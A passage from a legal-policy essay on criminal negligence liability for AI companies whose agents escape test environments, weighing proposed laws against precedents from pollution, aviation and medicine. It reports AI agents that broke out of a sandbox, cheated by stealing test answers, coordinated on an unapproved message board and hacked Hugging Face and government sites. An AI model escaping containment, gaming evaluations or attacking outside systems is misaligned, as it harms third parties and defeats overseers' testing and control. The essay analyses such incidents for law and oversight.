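| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, section 39 (lapsed) | Making an AI system available | Knowledge or recklessness | Serious harm to an individual, or substantial damage to their property | Any person or company | No exception; "lawful excuse" undefined |
| Italy, first paragraph | Omitting safety or oversight measures for a high-risk system | Intent or gross negligence | Concrete danger | People from design to professional use, and their companies | No exception |
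| Italy, second paragraph | Altering a high-risk system without lawful control of it | Intent | Concrete danger | Outsiders | No exception |
| GUARD Act, Senate text | Making a chatbot publicly available | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None beyond the chatbot's conduct towards minors | Whoever releases it | Not mentioned, but private testing falls outside |
| Britain, image generators | Possessing, making, adapting or supplying one | No intent to harm a child needed | None | Anyone | Authorised testers only |
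| Texas (civil) | Developing or deploying AI for a forbidden purpose | Mostly intent | None | Developers and deployers | Defence if testing finds the violation |

Only Texas and Britain passed laws that provide for testers. The Texas Act included a defence from the day it took effect, while the British government added its provision partway through the bill's passage. The drafters in Canada and Italy and the sponsors of the GUARD Act left testing out. Britain probably noticed the problem because the test and the crime were the same act, so even a generous reading of the law would not have protected testers. Under the other texts, testers can usually argue that their work is lawful, which makes the risk easier for drafters to overlook.

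Whether a law mentions testing is a poor guide to how well it protects testers. The Canadian bill and the Senate's version of the GUARD Act never mention testing, but they apply only to released systems, so an engineer testing in private has more freedom under them than under the British scheme. That limit does not help a researcher who publishes a modified model, and none of the six provisions in the table includes a defence written for such a researcher.

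## The 2026 test escapes and the proposals for negligence crimes

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems that involved "tens of thousands of automated actions". Five days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had escaped a test environment to steal the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them.

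*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but meant the environment to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

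Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI then released details slowly. When other AI executives demanded more, OpenAI promised a public technical report after it finished a review with outside advisers, but it gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to publish the details of the hack. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

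By the end of September, AI companies had reported several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) mentions Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI, and says such escapes had gone from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks.

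On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, spoke of recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. A Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists these attacks and another incident that a witness described. In that incident, a model guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, and there were more than 2,800 login attempts. The water case is easier for the law because a person wanted to break in and used a model to do it, whereas nobody in the test escapes wanted to break in.

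### A crime with no criminal

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have an obvious charge under the CFAA, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

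American law can find a company guilty based on almost any employee's intent, but some employee must have had that intent. According to Johnson, no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading AI company directed, asked or even suggested that agents hack anyone. Ohm drew the same conclusion and told the hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

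Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. His opinion deserves some weight because he helped develop the policy that steers prosecutors away from good-faith researchers and knows how the department reads the fault requirement. He also doubted that amending the Act would help, since Congress meant laws like it to be technology-neutral.

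One argument against a charge is that the department's charging policy requires knowledge, and an engineer who believes that his test is sealed off doesn't know the facts that make the access unauthorised. The stronger obstacle is the word "intentionally" in the statute, which only Congress can change. The President's June 2026 executive order on CFAA enforcement could not have removed that obstacle, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue but can't alter the elements of a crime.

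#### Escapes that keep happening

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents escaped could say it hadn't known they could behave that way. After a second, third or fourth incident, he said, no company can claim that, and a further hack is at a minimum "knowing".

The strength of this argument depends on whether a court considers each test separately or the programme as a whole. Suppose a company has run 1,000 tests and agents escaped from four of them. The chance that the next test ends in an escape is about 0.4%, so the engineer who starts it doesn't know that it will. If the company runs another 1,000 tests in the same way, the chance of at least one escape is about 98%, so the managers who approved the whole programme can be almost certain of a break-in somewhere.

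Even the managers may fall outside the Act. The main access offence requires intent, not just knowledge, and a company that spends money on preventing escapes can truthfully say it doesn't intend the next one. Courts sometimes treat a result as intended if the accused knew it was practically certain, so Kajunju's argument isn't hopeless. It works better as an argument for recklessness, which only requires that the company saw a substantial risk and took it without good reason. But the CFAA accepts recklessness only for damage that results from an intentional break-in.

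The security writer Bruce Schneier compares the escapes with the Morris worm. In both cases a test went much further than the people running it wanted, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers.

A company would be in a worse legal position if its staff noticed an escape and let it continue. ITPro mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. If the allegations are right, they help OpenAI's defence, despite hurting its reputation, because staff who weren't watching can't have known. The law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but poor logs aren't enough to prove it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

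The best argument for a negligence offence is that a law requiring intent or knowledge leaves a company that doesn't monitor its agents safer from prosecution than one that does.

#### The same gap in Britain

English law reaches much the same result in a different way. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers those that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. Recklessness about the consequences is enough for sections 3 and 3ZA, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised. An engineer whose model escapes unexpectedly does not know that anything unauthorised is happening.

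Britain's newer rules on companies don't help prosecutors either. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies only if a senior manager has committed an offence, and none of the failure-to-prevent offences covers computer misuse. A British prosecutor would therefore need to identify a person who had the required knowledge, just as an American prosecutor needs to identify one who had the required intent.

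### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley, a Republican, said on 29 September that he would introduce a bill on liability for AI agents. Two days later he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. The name is easy to confuse with the "AI AGENT Act" (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner had already introduced on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Going by its full title, Warner's bill covers access to AI agents and "nondiscriminatory transfer" rather than liability.

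Accounts of the new bill's status differ. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. In press releases carried by Targeted News Service the same day, the two senators said only that they "announced" it, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later of plans to introduce it. "Announced" is the safer description, and either way the bill was a proposal at its earliest stage.

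Murphy's release was blunter than Hawley's. Its headline in Targeted News Service promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

#### Reckless, or careless?

The accounts also differ on how much fault a developer must have to be liable. Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment". At the hearing, Hawley spoke of making a product "in a reckless kind of way".

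葉 gives a more detailed summary, published after the joint announcement. The bill would amend the CFAA and create both criminal and civil liability:

- **Operators**, the people who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

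Only the bill's wording can settle the matter, but the second account is probably closer to what the senators announced. That account is later and more specific, and it still uses the word "reckless", but for operators. A reporter summarising an earlier promise could easily have applied the word to both groups.

A developer is reckless only if it saw the danger, but a "should have known" standard also covers one that never noticed it. 葉's summary also includes no requirement of a gross departure from reasonable care, which the *Model Penal Code* requires for criminal negligence. A jury might therefore convict a developer for carelessness that would ordinarily lead only to a civil claim. The GUARD Act, which Hawley also sponsored, requires at least reckless disregard, so the new bill would set the minimum level of fault one step lower.

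The "should have known" requirement may also exclude very few developers. It concerns whether the agent was capable of hacking, not whether it was likely to hack anyone. Every leading AI company measures its models' cybersecurity capabilities, and after July 2026 none could plausibly claim ignorance. Nearly all of them would meet this requirement from the day the law took effect, so guilt would depend almost entirely on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

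In the bill, "safeguards" could mean only the training that makes a model refuse to attack other people's computers, or it could also include containment, such as cutting a test machine off from the internet. OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in July, because a model that refuses every request to hack can't be tested for how well it hacks. If only refusals count, a developer running such a test has no safeguard from the moment it begins. If containment also counts, a developer could switch off refusals behind a well-built barrier and still have reasonable safeguards. The broader reading makes much more sense, and one added clause could make it explicit.

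#### Who could prosecute, and whom

According to 葉, the bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general take legal action against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking crimes. The Chinese verb in that passage can mean either "prosecute" or "sue". If the states could only sue, the provision would resemble many consumer laws, but a power to prosecute would let fifty more offices bring charges under the main federal hacking law. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research would not bind those offices.

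Attempt and conspiracy fit an intentional crime better than a careless one. A person can ordinarily attempt only what she means to do, so a developer that carelessly left a model unguarded could hardly have attempted the resulting break-in. These words are probably meant for operators, particularly those who send an agent to attack somebody but don't succeed.

Murphy said executives of the responsible companies should face punishment and could go to prison. The summary doesn't explain how they would be liable. An executive might personally count as a developer, or might have helped commit the offence. Otherwise Congress would have to borrow the rule from *United States v. Park*, under which an officer is guilty of a violation he had the power to prevent. An executive convicted under that rule could then go to prison, a far harsher penalty than the $250 in fines John Park received.

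The summary lists no exemption for research or testing, and its definitions, as far as they go, could cover people outside the big companies. A security tester who uses an agent to look for flaws in a client's network is an operator, and an academic who retrains a free model and posts it online may be a developer. That alone doesn't make either of them a criminal, but they would have to rely on the fault standard to avoid liability, as OpenAI would.

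State legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Florida's attorney general made a separate proposal in September 2026. A federal exemption for researchers wouldn't by itself protect them from prosecution under state law.

### Punishing the company for what its software did

Darryl Slabe proposes a failure-to-prevent offence, like those Britain uses for bribery and fraud, that would apply to AI companies and not to individual engineers. The prosecution would have to show that the company's AI caused the harm, and the company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

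The main attraction is that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind within the company. They would have to show which company's system did the damage, which was simple in July because OpenAI said its system was responsible. The company would then have to produce records of what it checked, who approved the test, and how quickly someone could have stopped it. Since the company has this evidence and the prosecutor doesn't, there is some logic in making the company prove these points. American constitutional law generally allows this. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court held that a state may make the accused prove a defence, provided that the prosecution still proves every element of the crime.

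The British model would need adapting, however, because each British offence starts with a crime by a human being, and an AI version would have none to start from. A legislature would need a different starting point, such as an act by an AI system that would have been unauthorised access if a person had done it on purpose. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would also cover an agent that follows a broken link into a private folder, so the offence would need a threshold of harm too.

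Companies would also want to know in advance what counts as reasonable. When Parliament created the bribery offence in 2010, it required the government to publish guidance on the procedures that would protect a company. There is no comparable agreement yet about how to confine an AI agent that may try to escape. Until there is, a company that had done its best might not be able to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

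Slabe's proposed offence applies to organisations, so someone who works alone couldn't commit it. For outside researchers, that is one clear advantage over the Hawley–Murphy bill. A small charity or a university laboratory could still commit the offence, unless the law set a minimum size, as Britain's fraud offence does.

#### Software as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes extending the rule that makes companies liable for what their employees do. He argues that the law should treat software as a corporate employee when a company substantially controls it and gets substantial benefits from it. If such an "employed algorithm" caused harm, the company would be liable as though a human employee had done the same thing, which would turn Ohm's word substitution into a rule of law.

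The idea responds to an unfairness. Suppose two companies do the same work, one with employees and the other with software. If an employee hacks a rival, the first company can be convicted, but the second escapes conviction for the same act because it replaced the employee with software. Companies would then have a legal reason to automate the tasks that most often lead to crimes.

The rule is hard to apply to the July escapes because an employee's crime counts against the company only if he meant, at least in part, to benefit it. The agents' job was to take a test, and they cheated on it. A prosecutor could compare them with the ambitious employee in the Justice Department's guidance, whose own success depended on his firm's. But OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and stolen answers gave it a false result. An employee who deceives his employer in this way usually isn't acting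 for the employer's benefit. Courts would also have to decide when a program "intends" anything. The agents' messages to each other might be evidence of planning, but a plan recorded in a log is probably not the sort of intention Congress had in mind.

Even if these problems could be solved, Slabe could still object that a company's precautions would make no difference to its guilt. Diamantis's supporters could answer that employers are already subject to this rule, and that prosecutors and judges consider good precautions when they choose charges and sentences. But an employer can expect most of its staff to know that burglary is wrong. A developer runs some tests because it doesn't know how a new model will behave, so making it guilty of whatever the model unexpectedly does would punish it for testing.

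These proposals differ widely in how they would treat three versions of the same accident. In each version, a company tests a model with reduced safeguards, and the model breaks into another firm's server and copies its files.

| | Managers knew of a gap in the barrier and went ahead | Nobody checked the barrier | Careful checks; the model used a flaw nobody knew of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA as it stands | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
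| "Reckless design" | Guilty, unless the risk was justifiable | Probably not guilty, if nobody saw the risk | Not guilty |
| No reasonable safeguards, and should have known | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Slabe's failure to prevent | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, if it can prove its checks |
| Diamantis's employed algorithm | Guilty, if the software's conduct counts as intentional | Same | Same |

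The proposals disagree most about the middle column of the table. A recklessness standard doesn't cover a company that never considered the risk, which is awkward when newspapers have been reporting the danger since July. In practice fewer companies may escape liability this way than the table suggests, because a jury could infer from the publicity that someone at the company knew of the risk. This makes recklessness a more useful standard in 2027 than it would have been in 2025, and weakens the case for a lower one.

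### Lawsuits and regulators instead

Opponents of a new crime can point out that other branches of law regularly deal with careless companies. Ohm told the hearing that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, together with state tort law, could hold AI companies to account in civil courts. He praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new problems. A civil claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case.

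Civil law also has gaps. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice unless it broke a specific rule or an earlier order. Many states restrict negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, and most victims of a computer break-in lose money and time. Hugging Face's chief executive was well placed to ask for $100 million of computing power because he runs a well-known company and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. A university whose website an agent damaged couldn't expect the same response.

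LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested filling some of these gaps by amending the CFAA to let people sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, and an unintended escape probably isn't one. It also bars claims for negligent software design. An amendment would therefore have to make an agent's attack a separate ground for suing and exempt such suits from the 2001 bar. Ohm also proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes serious physical injury or death. That rule would have been powerful in the water utility case if somebody had been poisoned, but it wouldn't have applied in the Hugging Face case, where nobody was hurt.

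Several members of Congress prefer lawsuits to prosecutions, including Hawley in another of his bills. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could bring a product liability claim. Senator Hawley's office argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that this gives companies a reason to design for safety and not rush to market. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties. Third-party lawsuits matter here because the firms broken into by escaped agents are usually not the developer's customers and have no contract with it.

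The White House has relied on industry promises, and Roll Call reports that President Trump has urged restraint on regulation so that the United States can compete with China. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, AI executives met him and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he called "morally binding". It says that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and sets out layers of controls and audits. If a company publicly commits to an audit and then skips it, the Federal Trade Commission might call that deceptive, and a jury might treat the commitment as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But no one can enforce the commitment directly, and Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that Congress could not just rely on voluntary commitments.

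Other bills would have regulators act before or soon after an accident. A House bill on an AI "kill switch", unveiled after OpenAI's disclosure, would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Representative Lieu's office. Another would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. According to PYMNTS, these incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or get around its safeguards, so an escape could count even if the model never reached anyone else's computer. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked for "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development.

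Under these rules, a regulator can tell a company beforehand what it must check, and can learn from near misses that no prosecutor would hear about. A prosecution begins only after the harm, and jurors must then decide what was reasonable months earlier. For most escapes, the rules therefore seem a better use of the law than a negligence crime. The argument is weaker for companies that treat fines as a cost of doing business or ignore the regulator altogether, and a criminal offence would be most useful against them.

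### Whether Europe's rules cover a test

The European Union already has a regulator with powers over the largest AI models, but lawyers dispute whether its AI Act applies to tests like OpenAI's. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, this exempts an internal test of an unreleased model, whatever the outcome.

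The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably doesn't apply to an escape. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, meant to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. A developer whose agents escaped had planned to keep the test inside such an environment.

Supporters of a wider reading have a better argument in article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. They must also report serious incidents. The word "development" would have little purpose if nothing before release could count. A company might answer that the duty belongs to developers with a model already on the market, and covers only what goes wrong with that model. On that view, the exclusion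 wouldn't apply if the escaped model was one the company was retesting and Europeans could already use, but a more capable, unreleased successor could fall outside the Act entirely.

That would be a strange result, since the unreleased model is likely to be the more dangerous of the two and the company knows less about it. Under the exclusion, research must still comply with other EU law, and national hacking laws still apply, but those hacking laws require that somebody meant to break in.

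## What criminal negligence does to testing and reporting

A negligence crime could increase or reduce testing by AI developers, depending largely on how courts treat developers who tested. Supporters expect it to make developers look harder for dangerous flaws, because ignorance would no longer protect them. But a test leaves a record that a prosecutor can use to argue that the developer saw a danger and did too little about it.

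### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company is about to release a model with a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. An unfixed flaw causes serious harm 30% of the time. A test costs 2 and has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. A fix costs 5 and a conviction costs 100. In the example, the company cares only about these costs, and prosecutors win every case the law allows.

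If the law punishes a company only for flaws it knows about, a company that doesn't test faces no penalty. Not testing is therefore cheaper than testing, which means paying for the test and, 8% of the time, for a fix. The company will always fix a flaw it knows about, because leaving it would mean a 30% chance of losing 100.

If the law punishes negligence and courts accept testing as reasonable care, a company that releases its model untested faces a 3% chance of conviction. A company that tests can't be convicted even if its test missed the flaw, so testing costs the same as before and is now cheaper than releasing the model untested.

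Now suppose that prosecutors use the test records to convict the company whenever harm follows. If the test found the flaw, they argue that the company knew of the danger and fixed it badly. If the test missed it, they argue that the records show a poor test. Suppose also that a fixed flaw still causes harm 10% of the time. A company that tests would then have a 0.8% chance of being convicted over a flaw it fixed and a 0.6% chance of being convicted over a flaw it missed.

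| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only knowledge is a crime | 0 | 2 + (10% × 80% × 5) = 2.4 | Not testing |
| Negligence is a crime, and testing counts as due care | 10% × 30% × 100 = 3.0 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | Testing |
| Test records convict whenever harm follows | 3.0 | 2 + 0.4 + (8% × 10% × 100) + (2% × 30% × 100) = 3.8 | Not testing |

Under the last rule the company doesn't test, although testing would cut the chance of harm from 3% to 1.4%.

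These results depend on the numbers. When testing counts as due care, the company tests only if harm leads to a conviction at least 80% of the time, because below that rate not testing costs less than 2.4. If a conviction cost more than 150, the company would test even under the last rule, because testing more than halves its chance of conviction.

The deterrent is much stronger if records make convictions easier to get. Suppose prosecutors could convict a company that hadn't tested only half the time, because it has no documents for them to use. Not testing would then cost 1.5, and testing would be worthwhile only if a conviction cost more than 2,400.

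The example leaves out lawsuits and lost customers. If harm would cost the company more than 150 in these losses, it would test even if the crime required knowledge. It also assumes that tests are safe, which they weren't in July 2026, and that all tests are equally good. A company that wants only a record of due care might buy a cheap test that finds very little. The example also treats the company as one person, but the company pays for the test, while the engineer who records the results may go to prison.

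### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can already treat some people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a Hong Kong company copied a French rival's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The case was civil, but the Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law.

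The company in the invented example isn't wilfully blind just because it releases the model, since it would have to believe that a flaw was highly probable and it puts the chance at only 10%. If early trials raised that estimate to 90%, and a manager then cancelled the remaining tests so that no report would exist, a prosecutor would have a good case of wilful blindness.

Wilful blindness applies to a manager who has nearly found out about a danger, but not to one who never started looking. If the law punishes only people who knew of the danger, a company that runs no tests may be safer from prosecution than one that starts testing and stops when the results look bad. Making negligence a crime would remove that advantage, as long as courts gave companies credit for testing.

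### Negligent pollution under the Clean Water Act

The closest American precedent is the Clean Water Act, which since 1987 has made negligent pollution a separate offence from knowing pollution. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hanousek* (1999). Edward Hanousek supervised a railway's rock-quarrying project in Alaska, a few feet from an oil pipeline. Contractors had covered about 300 feet of the pipe before he took over. While he was in charge, they protected only the part under a movable work platform. In October 1994 a contractor's digger clearing fallen rocks from the track broke an exposed section, spilling 1,000 to 5,000 gallons of heating oil into the Skagway River.

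Hanousek wanted the judge to tell the jury that criminal negligence means a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, as in the *Model Penal Code*. The judge instead defined it as "the failure to use reasonable care", and the jury convicted him. His sentence included six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the instruction because the criminal provision requires only that the defendant acted "negligently", while a provision on civil penalties in the same statute uses the term "gross negligence". The Tenth Circuit (2005) likewise held that the Act covers "any act of ordinary negligence" that leads to a discharge.

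A court could read the "should have known" standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill the same way, unless the final text requires gross negligence.

Prosecutors have used the pollution offence sparingly. Solow and Sarachan (2002), in *Criminal Negligence Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act*, counted 117 cases from 1987 to 2000, or about eight a year. Most involved extraordinary harm such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, serious harm with gross negligence, a plea bargain down from a felony, or a negligence charge added to more serious ones. Even Hanousek's case included a charge of conspiring to mislead the Coast Guard. The jury acquitted him of that charge, but Solow and Sarachan think the alleged cover-up explains why the government treated the spill in his case as a crime. Both men had run the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, so they were partly describing their own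 decisions.

In at least one case, prosecutors counted a failure to test against the company. In 2001 a maker of car lights pleaded guilty after releasing more than 1.5 million gallons of wastewater, which killed over 100 tons of fish in an Indiana river. Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that employees had cut back the treatment of the water and failed to test whether it still met legal limits. The company didn't admit every allegation, but the prosecutors took the approach that makes testing worthwhile in the invented example.

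None of this measures whether the offence made companies test more. With about eight cases a year nationwide, many managers could reasonably have ignored the risk. The Act also requires testing more directly, since permit holders usually have to sample their discharges and send the results to the regulator.

#### Audits

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also rewards companies that look for their own violations. Under its audit policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through its own audits can avoid the punitive part of a civil penalty. The company must disclose the violation within 21 days, normally correct it within 60, and meet several other conditions. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting such a company, but it doesn't promise this to individuals. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and the Justice Department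 can still bring a case.

Some states went further and created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's audit report out of evidence. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993. The EPA opposed these laws because a privilege can hide evidence of wrongdoing from regulators and the public. A privilege also protects companies that find a problem and tell nobody, while the EPA's policy helps only those that disclose it.

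Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. This suggests that threats and protection work together to encourage reporting, though the study was observational. Most environmental violations are also much less serious than an AI system breaking into another company.

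### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation regulators want to hear about mistakes that nearly caused accidents, but pilots have reason to keep quiet about them. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976. The aviation regulator won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an inadvertent violation that she reports within ten days, if she meets certain other conditions. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

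The European Union has a broader system under Regulation 376/2014, which makes many reports compulsory. Authorities and companies may not use reports to attribute blame, and employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct. They also don't cover "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care, if it causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. People in aviation call this approach, which punishes gross negligence but not honest mistakes, a "just culture".

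The exception is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of criminal negligence, so the system protects people who were ordinarily careless and allows punishment for the worst conduct. But the ban on proceedings applies "without prejudice to" national criminal law. A country that makes ordinary negligence a crime can still prosecute a pilot who reported her own mistake, unless it chooses to protect her.

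Reports rose after the regulation took effect in November 2015. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a larger increase than air traffic growth would explain. Accidents per million flights also fell, but the Commission drew no firm conclusion about whether the regulation caused this.

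The increase in reports is the best large-scale figure available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of legal protection, because the regulation also widened the duty to report and standardised the forms. Some of the protection was largely not put into practice. Only seven countries had any arrangement between aviation and judicial authorities about the use of reports, and only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of a body in their country responsible for just culture. The Commission sent formal notices to ten governments that had failed to designate such a body, according to a report on EU Monitor.

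### Medicine

Hospitals also depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and some countries prosecute them for mistakes that kill patients. In 1999, a nurse at a Tokyo hospital injected a patient with antiseptic after mistaking it for a blood thinner, and the patient died. The case drew attention to a Japanese law that requires doctors to report "unusual" deaths to the police within 24 hours.

In *Doctor as criminal*, Starkey and Maeda (2010) examined police figures from 1998 to 2008. Doctors' reports of deaths rose by an average of about 19 a year, and the number of cases that police sent to prosecutors rose by about nine a year. Reports by families and others didn't rise significantly. The threat of prosecution therefore didn't stop doctors from reporting. Fear of breaking the reporting law may have made doctors report more, but Starkey and Maeda say the causes are unclear.

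Deaths are hard to hide, though, so these figures are weak evidence about near misses or flaws that only a test would reveal. Starkey and Maeda also say that prosecutions led doctors to avoid risky patients. In thousands of cases a year, more than 11 hospitals refused an ambulance patient before one accepted, most often citing "difficulty of treatment". If AI developers reacted the same way, they might keep running routine tests but drop the ones most likely to go wrong, such as tests of what a model can do with its safeguards reduced.

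#### After two convictions

In Nashville, nurse RaDonda Vaught gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught promptly reported the error. The hospital fired her eight days later, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and a second felony. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study, examines the fear her prosecution caused among nurses. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, argues that hospital managers must now restore nurses' faith in the system, but adds that nurses were afraid even before the verdict. Neither paper shows that nurses reported fewer errors.

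In 2015, an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. Doctors in training write reflections on their mistakes, and many believed that prosecutors had used hers against her. The organisation that defended her said the jury never saw her training portfolio, but the belief persisted. One trainee quoted in *I feel many of my reflections are forced* concluded that "certain reflections should be edited". Fewer trainees in that study mentioned legal fears than other difficulties with writing reflections, though those who did felt strongly. A survey, *Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees*, also found that some trainees worried about how the medical regulator might use their reflections.

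Like the surveys of security researchers, these studies rely on people's own accounts. They do suggest that staff may keep writing reports but leave out whatever could incriminate them, a problem that counting reports would miss. An AI company's testers could do the same, leaving it with a complete set of test reports that omit the most important findings.

Fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* found that more than three-quarters of the junior doctors had experienced a safety incident in the past year, but fewer than half had filed a report. Those who hadn't filed one were less familiar with the system, while those who had filed one complained about the time it took and the lack of feedback. Unal and Intepeler (2020), in *Medical error reporting software program development*,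 describe a hospital whose children's units replaced paper forms with an anonymous web system. The rate of medication error reports rose by 234%. Anonymity can't explain the whole increase, because a web form is also easier to fill in.

### The Uber case

The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, alarmed some security professionals, partly because it involved a bug bounty. In October 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach, hackers got in again by much the same method and downloaded the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

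Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bounty programme in return for deleting the data and signing a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the break-in as research and omitted the download. Nobody told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

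In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a federal felony and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

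Neither crime concerned weak security or the payment of a bounty. According to Courthouse News, Sullivan's lawyer argued that a bounty agreement authorised the hackers' access after the fact, and that nobody had ever been prosecuted after such an agreement. The Ninth Circuit answered that access is authorised only if permission exists when the access takes place. This rule also protects honest researchers, because a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it, making a criminal of someone who had followed its rules. The court left open whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

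#### What a duty to report would add

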